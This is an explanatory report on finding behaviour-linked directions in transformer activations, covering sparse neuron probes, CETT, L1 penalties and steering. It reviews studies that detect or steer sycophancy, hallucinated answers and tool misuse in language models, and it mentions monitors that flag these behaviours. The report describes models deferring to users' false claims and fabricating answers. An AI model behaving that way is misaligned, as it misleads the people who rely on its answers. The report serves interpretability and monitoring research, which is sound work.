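# Finding behaviour-linked directions in transformer activations: sparse probes and Fisher directions

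## What is a behaviour-linked direction?

A behaviour-linked direction is a vector in the space of a large language model's activations along which examples of a behaviour lie, on average, further out than examples without it. Activations are the long lists of numbers that the model computes from a prompt and then turns into probabilities for the next piece of text. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of these models, search the activations for signs of behaviours such as inventing a fact, flattering the user, giving in to a false claim or misusing a tool. A monitor could use a behaviour-linked direction to flag the behaviour while the model is still writing, and a developer might use it to weaken the behaviour without retraining the model.

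There are many ways to compute a behaviour-linked direction, and this report covers two families of them. Sparse probes predict the behaviour from a small number of the model's neurons. Fisher directions correct either for how much activations vary regardless of the behaviour or for how sensitive the model's output is to changes in activations. Both families build on a few parts of the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models.

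### Residual stream, neurons and write vectors

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward block (or MLP), which processes each token position separately. Each block adds its output to the vector at each position, so the vector is always the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all the blocks so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. A researcher who adds another vector to it is therefore doing the same kind of operation as a layer. The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones.

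A feed-forward block contains hidden units, its neurons. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, write the output of the block, leaving out constant terms, as a weighted sum:

FFN(x) = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₙvₙ

Here x is the vector that enters the block, and mⱼ is the activation of neuron j, which changes with every token. The neuron's write vector, vⱼ, is a column of the block's output matrix and stays fixed after training. The activation only sets how much of the write vector is added to the residual stream. Newer models compute mⱼ as a product of two terms, one of which acts as a gate, but the sum has the same form. The smallest GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons, which gives 36,864 write vectors of 768 numbers each.

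People can name the content of some of these vectors. Geva and colleagues sampled write vectors from GPT-2 and had annotators inspect the 30 tokens that each vector promotes most strongly. The annotators matched 37% of the tokens to a concept, compared with 16% for random vectors.

### From labelled transcripts to a vector

Take a user who believes that 18 − 12 = 5 and asks the model what it thinks. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, sort the possible exchanges by two facts, whether the user is right and whether the reply repeats the user's claim:

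| | Reply: 6 | Reply: 5 |
|---|---|---|
| User claims 6 | genuine agreement | incorrect disagreement |
| User claims 5 | correct disagreement | sycophantic agreement |

They keep only problems that the model can solve when nobody suggests an answer. The correct answer must be about 2.7 times as probable as the runner-up and must appear in at least 80% of 50 sampled replies. Without this filter, mistakes the model makes because it doesn't know the answer would be counted as deference.

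The researchers then run the model over each transcript and save h, the residual-stream vector at one token after one layer. They average h over the transcripts that show the behaviour, average it over those that do not, and subtract:

w = (mean h with the behaviour) − (mean h without it)

This is the mean difference, the simplest behaviour-linked direction, and it requires no training.

The vector has two uses. To read with it, one computes the score w·h for a new transcript by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and summing. A simple classifier that predicts a label from activations in this way is called a probe, and its weights may come from the mean difference or from training. The usual measure of a probe's quality is AUROC, the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Suppose two sycophantic transcripts score 3 and 1, and two honest ones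 score 2 and 0. The sycophantic transcript scores higher in three of the four sycophantic-honest pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Chance gives 0.5. Vennemeyer and colleagues separated sycophantic from genuine agreement with an AUROC above 0.97 in the middle layers of Qwen3-30B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba.

Writing with the vector, or steering, means replacing h with h + a·w while the model runs, where a sets the strength. If w is the raw mean difference, a = 1 moves the average activation without the behaviour exactly onto the average with it. On clean arithmetic problems, steering the same Qwen model along the sycophantic direction changed the rate of sycophantic agreement by 16.6 percentage points, averaged over layers, while neither genuine agreement nor praise moved by much more than one point on average. The effect was small on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular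 misconceptions. The model agreed with misinformation 49.8% of the time before steering, 52.7% after a strong push towards sycophancy and 45.3% after an equally strong push away from it.

### Token, average, layer

A transcript of 50 tokens in a 32-layer model has 1,600 residual-stream vectors. The mean difference uses one per transcript, and the choice of vector matters a great deal. Vennemeyer and colleagues computed the direction at several token positions in one layer of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. The direction ranked held-out arithmetic transcripts with an AUROC of 0.97 at the final token, but 0.68 two tokens earlier. They also compared the direction from arithmetic with one from general factual claims, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarity was 0.68 at the final token but −0.12 two tokens earlier, so the two datasets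 did not yield a common direction at the earlier position.

One can also average over tokens, and whether that helps depends on where in the text the behaviour shows. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, compared averaging with reading only the last token on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their sycophancy transcripts contain replies such as "I believe the city of Bishkek is in Germany", which differ from the honest version almost only in the last word. Reading the last token worked best there, and averaging diluted the signal with the shared template. For recognising high-stakes conversations, where the evidence is spread throughout the text, their best averaging probe reached 0.77 on unfamiliar conversations and the last-token probes reached 0.69. Tokens that reveal the label must be excluded. In their deception data, the opening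 instruction tells the model to be honest or deceptive, so a probe that included those words could get the label directly from them.

*H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a study of neurons that predict fabricated answers, averages neuron activity separately over the words that contain the factual answer and over the remaining words. Its probe must distinguish wrong answers from the surrounding text as well as from right answers.

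A direction's meaning can depend on the layer it comes from. In Llama-3.3-70B, a classifier based on mean differences mistook 4,213 of 10,000 sycophantic agreements for genuine ones in the early layers, compared with 749 in the late layers. A direction labelled "sycophancy" but taken from an early layer would largely represent agreement of any kind.

Researchers have to make all these choices before looking at the test results, because the best of 1,600 candidates will look good partly by luck. Bajwa and Poesio pick their layers using only training data. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) fixes the direction, layer, token position and strength before evaluating any test condition.

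### What the label tracks

Even with the position settled, the mean difference includes every average difference between the two groups of transcripts, and the behaviour may be only one of them. A sycophantic reply to the subtraction problem, for example, both agrees with the user and is false. Vennemeyer and colleagues can separate agreement from falsehood because their grid includes false replies that contradict the user. In Bajwa and Poesio's data, every sycophantic reply is false and every honest reply is true, so a direction for false statements would fit the labels just as well.

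Bajwa and Poesio also acknowledge that they did not check whether their probes merely detect that the reply agrees with the user. Genuine agreements make up 29% of their honest training examples. On that mix, a probe that detected only agreement would rank 71% of pairs correctly and tie on the rest, for an AUROC of about 0.855. Their best probe scored 0.976 on topics from its training data, which agreement alone cannot explain. It scored 0.879 on arithmetic, which was not in its training data. If the arithmetic examples have a similar mix, that score is barely better than detecting agreement alone would achieve.

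Better pairs remove some of the ambiguity. *THESIS-MoE* (2026) points out that forcing a conforming and a nonconforming answer may mix sycophancy with the representation of the answer itself. It instead holds the answer fixed and varies only whether the user states a belief. *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026) makes both members of each pair end on the same answer token. But with the answer fixed, the contrast tracks the presence of a user's opinion, and a model may well represent that opinion without conforming to it.

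It also matters whether the model wrote the reply itself, because text supplied to it may show only what it recognises, not what it does. Before steering, the Qwen model almost never agreed with a false claim on the filtered arithmetic problems, so the sycophantic transcripts must largely have been supplied to it. Gao and colleagues instead labelled the model's own behaviour. They sampled ten answers to each trivia question from the model and kept 1,000 questions that it always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong.

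### Single neurons and arbitrary directions

The mean difference usually has a nonzero entry in every dimension of the residual stream, and the individual entries mean little. Elhage and colleagues note that rotating the residual stream, together with all the matrices that interact with it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. The number of residual-stream coordinates a behaviour depends on therefore reflects an arbitrary choice of axes. Neurons are different because the block applies its nonlinear function to each one separately, so rotating their activations would change what the model computes. A sparse probe, which uses an L1 penalty to set most weights to zero, therefore makes most sense on neurons, where the claim that a behaviour depends on only a few is a claim about the model.

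A weighted set of neurons in one layer still defines a direction in the residual stream. If the probe gives neuron j the weight θⱼ, the direction is

u = θ₁v₁ + θ₂v₂ + … + θₙvₙ

Suppose two neurons in a toy model with a three-dimensional residual stream have weights 2 and 1, and their write vectors are (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, −1). Then u = 2(1, 0, 1) + 1(0, 1, −1) = (2, 1, 1). The residual stream would change by u if each neuron's activation rose by its weight.

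So u is a direction for writing, and scoring the block's output with it does not automatically reproduce the probe's scores. The probe computes θ·m from the neuron activations, while the score from u also depends on the overlaps vⱼ·vₖ between write vectors, including those of neurons with zero probe weight. The two scores would always agree only if the write vectors were perpendicular to each other and had length one. This is impossible in a typical block, which has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

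The probe used by Gao and colleagues takes as input each neuron's CETT, which is the size of the neuron's write divided by the size of the block's whole output at that token. Because CETT has no sign, a positive probe weight doesn't show whether the neuron adds or subtracts its write vector, and the conversion to u has to recover the sign from the activations. The selected neurons may also lie in different layers. Each layer then gets its own u, because later layers process what earlier ones have written.

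For directions computed from the residual stream itself, "Fisher" can refer to two different objects, both named after the statistician Ronald Fisher. Fisher's discriminant uses labelled activations, as the mean difference does, but it also adjusts for how activations vary among examples with the same label, so differences in noisy dimensions count for less. The Fisher information metric uses no behaviour labels. It measures how much the model's output probabilities change when an activation changes slightly, so researchers can use it to look for a change that has the wanted effect and disturbs little else. The metric depends on every layer above the one being studied, while the discriminant can be computed without running any of them.

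### Predicting a behaviour and causing it

A high AUROC shows that a direction and a label are correlated, but not that the direction causes the behaviour. In the subtraction example, h is recorded at the end of the reply, after the model has already written "5", so it cannot have caused the mistake. An activation recorded before the mistake could have contributed to it, but the residual stream may also contain information that later layers never use. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) note in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* that a direction can predict a concept by using variation that is only correlated with it.

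A direction can predict a behaviour without being useful for steering it. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) used the activations of Llama-3-8B-Instruct at the last token before the reply to predict agreement. At layer 24 the AUROC was 0.72, but steering at that layer had a negligible effect. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) compared steering in the residual stream, the feed-forward blocks and the attention blocks. According to the summary in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), sycophancy was linearly separable in all three, but steering worked only in a small subset of attention heads in the middle layers, and steering with probe directions from the residual stream failed.

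Evidence of causation requires an intervention that changes only the activation and tests whether the behaviour changes. The intervention needs a control, because any sufficiently large push alters a model's output. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* uses random vectors of the same length. Steering can also damage the text, which makes a change in behaviour harder to interpret. When Bajwa and Poesio steered Llama along the mean difference on arithmetic questions, the sycophancy score given by a second language model rose from about 1 to 9.4 out of 10. However, the same model scored the replies only 4.2 for coherence, compared with 9.2 at half the steering strength. With text that damaged, the high sycophancy score is weak evidence that steering made the model defer to the user.

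## How does a sparse probe pick out neurons?

A layer of a language model has thousands of neurons, and a sparse probe may use only a few of them, so training the probe means choosing neurons as well as weights. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) studies a basic version called the k-sparse probe, a linear classifier that reads the neurons of one layer and has at most k non-zero weights. With k = 1, it is a threshold on the activation of a single neuron.

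When k = 1, a computer can try every neuron in turn. Trying every set soon becomes impractical as k grows, because a layer of 3,072 neurons contains 4.7 million pairs and about 2 × 10²³ sets of eight. The general problem is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every case quickly, so researchers mostly rely on shortcuts.

### Choosing the k neurons

The simplest shortcuts score each neuron separately and keep the k highest. One score is the difference between the neuron's mean activation on examples with the feature and on examples without it. Another, the F-statistic, compares the variation between these two groups with the variation within them. A third, mutual information, measures how much knowing the activation reduces uncertainty about the label. Unlike the other two, it can give a high score to a neuron whose activation is either very high or very low when the feature is present.

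Other methods consider the neurons together. A researcher can train a probe on all the neurons with an L1 penalty and keep the k neurons with the largest absolute weights. Adaptive thresholding trains a probe, discards the neurons with the smallest weights, and retrains on the rest, repeating until only k are left. Optimal sparse probing uses a solver that can prove that no other set of k neurons fits the training data better, but this method is practical only for small k. Whichever method picks the neurons, Gurnee and colleagues then fit a new logistic regression to those neurons alone.

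They ran these probes on seven Pythia models from the research group EleutherAI, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and 12,288 to 524,288 neurons. They probed for more than 100 features, including the language of a text, the programming language of a file, parts of speech, two-word terms such as "social security", and the occupation of a named person. All of these are properties of the input text, not behaviours of the model.

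The table gives the F1 score on held-out text for five of the methods and for randomly chosen neurons. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged examples that have the feature, with recall, the share of examples with the feature that the probe flags. Each score is an average over models and features, using the best layer for each.

| How the neurons were chosen | F1 with 1 neuron | F1 with 8 neurons | Time (seconds) |
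|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.573 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Mean difference | 0.832 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| F-statistic | 0.832 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.886 | 32.2 |
| L1 probe | 0.818 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Optimal sparse probing | 0.831 | 0.902 | 53.0 |

The mean difference works as well as any other method for choosing a single neuron, and it takes a fraction of a second. The L1 probe does slightly worse than the mean difference with one neuron but slightly better with eight, probably because a method that scores neurons separately can pick several that carry the same information, while a jointly trained probe gains little from a duplicate. Optimal sparse probing did not perform best with eight neurons, but Gurnee and colleagues had to restrict it to the 50 neurons with the largest mean difference and stop it after a minute.

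Eight random neurons reach 0.755, which is surprisingly high. This may be partly because all the probes used neurons from a shortlist of 1,024 per layer, which was again chosen by mean difference. Even so, many neurons evidently carry some information about these features. A good score for a small set doesn't show that the rest of the layer lacks the information.

### Neurons for French and for Go code

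Some individual neurons matched a feature very closely. Gurnee and colleagues found one that is active on French text and another, in the seventh layer of the one-billion-parameter model, that is active on the word "return" only in code written in the Go programming language. They also set such neurons to zero and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. In the smallest model, removing one neuron raised the prediction loss on French text by 8% on average and barely changed the loss on other languages. In the largest model, removing one neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%.

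However, they avoid claiming that these neurons respond to only one feature. The French neuron is also active on French names in English text, and many of the code neurons are inactive inside comments. A neuron could also respond to something so rare that no ordinary sample of text would contain it. Ruling that out would require an exact definition of French and a search through billions of tokens.

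A probe's score can easily be misleading, as two of their other neurons show. One detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, but titles accounted for fewer than half of its activations on the full text. The rest came from section headings, which were so rare among the randomly sampled negative examples that they hardly affected the score. The other neuron seemed to detect the term "prime factors" until the researchers ran it on a wider body of text, where it activated on many unrelated phrases. Such neurons can still be useful in combination. For example, the summed activation of three of these neurons separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else the researchers tested.

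When a probe needs several neurons to detect a feature, the result is ambiguous in another way. A probe for athletes may need five neurons because each is weakly related to athletes in general, or because each responds to a different sport. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons for particular sports. The same ambiguity applies to behaviours, since "hallucination" may cover several kinds of error, each involving a few different neurons.

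They also looked for a neuron that marks falsehoods, using a dataset of true and false factual statements, but did not find one. Probes with few neurons did poorly, and accuracy kept rising until the probes used about 1,024 neurons, when it reached 90% in the best layer. They suspect that even this large probe detected a response to unexpected words rather than a representation of falsehood.

### Collecting consistent right and wrong answers

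Two years later, Gao and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion about hallucination. They used the model's own answers as data instead of sentences supplied to it, and their probe could choose neurons from every layer at once.

The training questions come from TriviaQA, a collection of general-knowledge questions with short answers. The model answers each question ten times, and only questions with all correct or all incorrect answers stay in the dataset. This removes questions that the model can answer correctly but sometimes gets wrong because it samples a wrong word. Refusals such as "I don't know" do not count as incorrect, so the 1,000 questions with consistently incorrect answers are ones where the model made up an answer every time.

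GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then marks the words in each response that contain the factual claim, such as "Paris" in "The answer is Paris".

### CETT

The next step is to measure how active each neuron is. A raw activation can be misleading, because a neuron with a high activation and a short write vector adds little to the residual stream. Gao and colleagues therefore use CETT, the size of the write relative to the block's output:

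CETTⱼ = |mⱼ| · ‖vⱼ‖ / ‖FFN(x)‖

The bars ‖ ‖ stand for the length of a vector. As before, mⱼ is the neuron's activation, vⱼ is its write vector and FFN(x) is the output of the block. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026), a study of invented references, is one of several papers that use this form of the measure.

The name CETT comes from research on making models faster. In *ReLU² Wins* (2024), it stands for "cumulative errors of tail truncation" and measures the relative error in a block's output from leaving out its weakest neurons. Leaving out about 70% of the neurons in LLaMA, an early Meta model, gave a CETT of only 0.2. *Sparsing Law* (2024) uses the term in the same sense. Gao and colleagues instead use CETT to mean the relative error from leaving out a single neuron.

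The toy block from the previous section has write vectors (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, −1). If the activations are 2 and 1, the neurons write (2, 0, 2) and (0, 1, −1), and the block outputs their sum, (2, 1, 1). Dividing the lengths of the writes, about 2.83 and 1.41, by the length of the output, about 2.45, gives CETT values of 1.15 and 0.58. These add up to more than 1 because the two writes partly cancel in the third coordinate. CETT is therefore not a fraction in the ordinary sense, although Gao and colleagues describe it as the fraction of the information flow that comes from a neuron. A neuron can have a high CETT even if other neurons undo most of what it writes.

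Each response gives two numbers per neuron: the average CETT over the answer tokens and the average over all other tokens. For Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model with 34 layers of 10,240 neurons each, that makes two vectors of 348,160 numbers per response.

### Labels

The probe learns from both vectors. Answer tokens from wrong responses get the label 1, and all other response tokens, including answer tokens from correct responses, get 0. The paper's label equation swaps 1 and 0 for the answer tokens, but its text makes clear that 1 means a hallucinated answer. If the labels were swapped, positive weights would mark neurons associated with correct answers.

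The choice of negative examples determines what a probe can learn. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a probe for politicians. If the negative examples are random words, the probe may detect names of people, and if they are all names of other people, it may detect anything political. Gao and colleagues include non-answer tokens as negative examples so that the probe will not pick neurons that are active throughout a bad response, and correct answers so that it will not pick neurons that are active on any factual claim.

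The second safeguard does not rule out neurons that respond to right and wrong answers alike. If each question contributes one response, the training set has 1,000 positive vectors and 3,000 negative ones, and 2,000 of the negatives come from non-answer tokens. A neuron that is equally active on right and wrong answers and silent elsewhere would separate the positives from two thirds of the negatives and tie with the rest, which gives an AUROC of about 0.83 on the training data. Such a neuron could still earn a positive weight. Some H-Neurons may therefore detect names and dates, which would help the probe tell answer tokens from other tokens.

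### The L1 penalty

With 348,160 features and a few thousand examples, many different sets of weights would fit the training data perfectly. The L1 penalty narrows the choice by making every non-zero weight costly. The probe turns its score for example i into a probability, pᵢ = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ·xᵢ)), and training minimises

L(θ) = −Σᵢ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] + λ(|θ₁| + |θ₂| + … + |θ_D|)

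Here xᵢ is the vector of CETT values, yᵢ is the label, θⱼ is the weight of neuron j and D is the number of neurons. The sum over examples is large when the probe gives a low probability to the correct label. The last term is the penalty, and λ sets its strength. Software often uses C = 1/λ instead. Gao and colleagues chose C partly by how well the model answered questions with the selected neurons switched off.

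To see why most weights end up at exactly zero, suppose that θⱼ is zero and one raises it by a tiny amount δ. The fit improves by about δ·gⱼ, where

gⱼ = Σᵢ (yᵢ − pᵢ) xᵢⱼ

and the penalty grows by δ·λ. The change pays off only if gⱼ is larger than λ. For a negative weight, gⱼ must be below −λ. Every neuron with a gⱼ between these limits keeps a weight of zero. A penalty on squared weights would not have this effect, because the cost of a tiny weight would be δ²·λ, which is negligible, and nearly every neuron would get some weight.

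Suppose a neuron has an average CETT of 0.04 on 1,000 wrong answers and 0.01 on 1,000 correct ones. When all weights are zero, every pᵢ is 0.5, so gⱼ = 0.5 × 1,000 × 0.04 − 0.5 × 1,000 × 0.01 = 15. This is well above λ = 1, so the neuron is a strong candidate for a nonzero weight. As other neurons gain weight, the probabilities move closer to the labels and gⱼ shrinks, so a neuron that repeats information from the others can end up with zero weight. If two neurons carry nearly the same information, the choice between them may be nearly arbitrary.

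The penalty's effect also depends on the scale of the features. If all the CETT values in the example were a hundred times smaller, gⱼ would be 0.15 and the neuron's weight would stay at zero, although the neuron would separate the two kinds of answer just as well. An L1 probe on CETT therefore favours neurons with large writes unless a researcher rescales the features first.

After training, Gao and colleagues keep only the neurons with positive weights, which they call H-Neurons. The probe also uses neurons with negative weights, which are more active on correct answers or on filler.

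### Detection in six models

For the test, the model gives one answer to each new question, and the probe uses only the answer tokens. This is harder than the training task because it includes questions that the model sometimes gets right. The test questions come from TriviaQA; NQ-Open, a set of questions that people typed into Google; BioASQ, a biomedical collection; and a set of questions about things that do not exist, such as an invented medicine. For comparison, Gao and colleagues trained classifiers on the same number of randomly chosen neurons. The table gives the percent accuracy with H-Neurons, then with random neurons.

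| Model | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | BioASQ | Invented things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 78.4 / 61.7 | 71.5 / 56.1 | 75.5 / 59.4 | 91.1 / 80.9 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 81.0 / 61.1 | 71.3 / 56.8 | 69.5 / 52.8 | 86.6 / 57.4 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 76.9 / 62.0 | 70.7 / 59.7 | 71.0 / 56.0 | 71.9 / 56.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 83.6 / 65.2 | 68.6 / 58.5 | 72.0 / 61.8 | 95.9 / 58.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1 / 56.1 | 63.3 / 53.0 | 66.0 / 52.9 | 43.1 / 50.6 |
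| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7 / 68.4 | 67.2 / 58.9 | 74.3 / 66.9 | 96.7 / 69.6 |

In every model, the H-Neurons predict whether an answer is wrong better than random neurons do, by 14 to 20 percentage points on TriviaQA and by 7 to 17 points on NQ-Open and BioASQ. They make up at most 0.35 per thousand of a model's neurons. In Gemma-3-4B the share is 0.10 per thousand, or about 35 neurons. A few dozen neurons therefore carry information about whether an answer is wrong, and some of it also applies to questions from other sources.

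The accuracies are moderate, and even the best probe on TriviaQA misjudges about one answer in six. This weakens the contrast with the search for a falsehood neuron, where Gurnee and colleagues needed about a thousand neurons to reach 90% accuracy, because no H-Neuron probe reaches 90% on real questions. The table doesn't include a probe that reads all the neurons, so it doesn't show how much accuracy is lost by reading only a few.

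The results for invented things vary most. Llama-3.1-8B scores 43.1%, which is worse than random neurons and below chance if the two classes are equally common. This is an exception to the paper's claim that H-Neurons outperform random neurons in all models and settings. The high scores in the same column also need careful interpretation. A truthful response to a question about a non-existent medicine has to decline to answer or say that the medicine is unknown, so a classifier could do well by recognising such refusals. This may be why random neurons already reach 80.9% in Mistral-7B. The training data contained no consistent refusals among the wrong answers, so how the probe treats refusals may be largely due to chance.

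Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), an independent group, later repeated the detection step in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*. They trained separate probes on three datasets for Gemma-3-4B and for MedGemma-4B, a medical version of the same model. They kept every neuron with a non-zero weight, which left between two and nine. Gemma's AUROC was 0.811 on TriviaQA, 0.974 on BioASQ and 0.628 on NQ-Open. MedGemma's scores followed the same pattern but were slightly lower.

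Cavus and colleagues conclude that they exceed the original results on TriviaQA and BioASQ, but the results are hard to compare. Their margin is the AUROC minus 0.5, while the original margin is the accuracy of H-Neurons minus that of random neurons. Balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on right and wrong answers, is closer to the original measure. By that measure, their Gemma probe does worse than the original on TriviaQA (71.2% against 76.9%) and NQ-Open (62.9% against 70.7%), and much better on BioASQ (91.6% against 71.0%). The BioASQ probe had the advantage of training on BioASQ questions, whereas Gao and colleagues trained only on trivia. Cavus and colleagues also count refusals as incorrect answers, so their probes may partly detect that the model declined to answer. The replication confirms that a handful of neurons can predict these labels well above chance, but the labels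 may not mean quite the same thing in the two studies.

### What CETT loses

CETT uses the absolute value of the activation, so it measures how much a neuron writes but not whether it writes along its write vector or opposite to it. This would hardly matter in the Pythia models, whose activation function never gives a value below about −0.17. But most newer models, including all six in the table, compute the activation as a product of two terms, and this product can be strongly positive or negative.

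Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2 on wrong answers and −2 on correct ones. It adds a vector to the residual stream in one case and subtracts the same vector in the other. A probe trained on signed activations could separate the two kinds of answer perfectly using this neuron alone. But in a block with thousands of neurons, flipping this neuron's sign would barely change the total output. Its CETT would therefore be almost the same in both cases, and giving it a weight would not help a probe trained on CETT.

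Ke, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools*, measured the effect of keeping the sign. They studied models that can call external tools such as search engines, and looked for three kinds of failure: calling a tool when none applies, failing to call a tool that is needed, and calling the right tool with invalid arguments. The failures come from the models' own responses. For invalid arguments, the researchers compared the generated calls with reference calls from three public datasets. Their feature is CETT without the absolute value,

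φⱼ = mⱼ · ‖vⱼ‖ / ‖FFN(x)‖

averaged over the tokens of the call, with a tiny constant in the denominator to avoid division by zero. They then trained an L1 probe on these features.

In Qwen3-8B, the AUROC for invalid arguments was 0.854 without the sign and 0.891 with it. Including the sign therefore cut the share of wrongly ranked pairs by about a quarter, from 14.6% to 10.9%. Across the models tested, the AUROC gain was between 0.02 and 0.04. The size of the writes alone provided most of the signal, but a useful part depended on their direction. It is unclear whether hallucination probes would gain as much, since this comparison covered only tool arguments.

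Averaging signed activations over tokens can make an active neuron look inactive. If a neuron has activations of 2 and −2 on successive tokens, its signed average is near zero, while its average CETT is high. A probe could use both averages for each neuron, but this would double the number of features.

Papers also differ in how they define CETT. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) follows the H-Neurons procedure but defines CETT as the activation times the length of the write vector. This version keeps the activation's sign and omits the division by the block's output, so neurons in layers with large outputs tend to have larger values. Because the L1 penalty depends on scale, the probe can select different neurons under the two definitions, even with the same model and data.

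### When random neurons do as well

Ke and colleagues also compared their chosen neurons with random ones, but their result was quite different from the one for H-Neurons. Before training a probe, they kept only the neurons with the largest average writes, taking the top 3% on failures and the top 3% on correct responses. These sets contained between 5,587 and 30,556 neurons. Probes trained on them reached an AUROC between 0.86 and 1.00, depending on the model and the failure. Probes trained on random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer scored within 0.011 of these values.

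One reason is the size of the sets. A set of thousands of random neurons probably contains good substitutes for any particular neuron, and the random sets in the H-Neurons comparison were much smaller. But size cannot be the whole explanation, because Ke and colleagues found no advantage over random sets even after reducing theirs to a few dozen neurons.

Some of these failures may be easy to detect. Without any intervention, Qwen3-4B made an unnecessary call on 53% of the prompts that offered no tool and on 1% of those that offered only an irrelevant one. The two kinds of prompt were about equally common, so a probe that detected only whether the prompt listed a tool would reach an AUROC of roughly 0.83 for unnecessary calls. The actual probe reached 0.994, so it used other information too, but much of its signal could come from whether a tool was listed, which many neurons are likely to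 reflect. Trivia questions contain no such obvious marker of a wrong answer, which may be why the choice of neurons made more difference there.

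## How is the number of neurons chosen?

A researcher can set the number of neurons in a sparse probe, k, directly or control it indirectly through the strength of the L1 penalty. The choice matters because the same data can yield a probe with one or two neurons or one with several hundred, and both may detect the behaviour about equally well.

### What the penalty does to the weights

The effect of the penalty is easiest to see in a simplified case. Suppose the probe is a linear regression, every neuron's activation has variance one, and no two neurons are correlated. One can then work out each weight separately. If r is the weight that a neuron would get without a penalty, its penalised weight is the θ that minimises

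½(θ − r)² + t|θ|

where t is the strength of the penalty. For positive r and θ, the slope of this expression is θ − r + t, which is zero at θ = r − t. If r is smaller than t, the slope is positive for every positive θ, so the minimum lies at zero. Negative weights follow the same pattern with the signs reversed. The result is the soft-threshold rule:

θ = sign(r) · max(|r| − t, 0)

| Raw weight | Weight at t = 0.3 | Weight at t = 0.5 |
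|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The number of selected neurons is the number of raw weights larger than t. A logistic probe on correlated neurons doesn't follow the formula exactly, but a stronger penalty (a smaller C) still tends to remove neurons and shrink the weights of those that remain.

Shrinkage distorts the relative weights of the selected neurons. At t = 0.3, the first neuron's weight goes from 2.25 times the second's to six times, so the second has little effect on the probe's output even though it was selected. Researchers can correct this by using the penalty only to choose the neurons, then training a new probe on them with little or no penalty, as Gurnee and colleagues do. In the example, this restores the two neurons' weights to 0.9 and 0.4.

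Without refitting, a penalty strong enough to remove useless neurons also shrinks the weights of useful ones. A researcher who tunes the penalty for accuracy therefore tends to choose a weak one and keep too many neurons. But refitted weights can be too large, because a neuron may have been selected partly because of a chance correlation in the training data.

The elastic net adds a penalty on squared weights to the L1 penalty. If the added penalty is ½sθ², each soft-thresholded weight is divided by 1 + s. With s = 0.5, soft-thresholded weights of 0.6 and 0.1 become 0.4 and 0.07, and the number of neurons stays the same. When neurons are correlated, the squared penalty also spreads weight among similar ones, so more of them may keep nonzero weights. Gurnee and colleagues use an elastic net in their adaptive thresholding method, but only to rank neurons for the next round of removal.

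### Looking for a plateau

Gurnee and colleagues used adaptive thresholding to train probes on k neurons, lowering k from 256 to 1, and compared their F1 scores. The curve of F1 against k often has no obvious corner, which makes it hard to choose k by finding where the score stops rising. When they selected neurons with an L1 probe, the second neuron raised the average F1 by 0.035 and the eighth by 0.004. Whether that counts as a plateau depends on how small a gain one ignores. The average also mixes features that need one neuron with features that need many, so it can rise smoothly even if each feature's curve has a sharp bend.

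The choice of k can also depend on whether the researcher looks at F1 or loss. For two-word terms such as "social security", Gurnee and colleagues plotted the probe's loss instead of its F1. The loss fell steadily as k grew and then stopped improving at a fairly clear break point, which they suggest may indicate how many neurons the model uses for the term. Loss can keep falling after F1 has levelled off, because it falls when the probe separates the classes by a wider margin, even if every example is already on the correct side. Using F1 may therefore lead to a smaller k.

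Ke and colleagues, who study tool misuse, replace the visual judgement with a formula. They choose the smallest number of neurons that achieves at least 95% of the AUROC from their full set of candidate neurons. This tolerance is looser than it sounds because chance is an AUROC of 0.5. For invalid arguments in Qwen3-4B, the full set reaches 0.886, so a score as low as about 0.842 is acceptable, which loses more than a tenth of the probe's advantage over chance.

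### Choosing C

*Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* trains separate hallucination probes for six domains, such as law and science, and chooses C by cross-validation. It divides the training questions into five groups. For each value of C (0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10), it trains on four groups and computes the AUROC on the fifth, repeating this until each group has been the test group once. It then keeps the value of C with the highest average AUROC.

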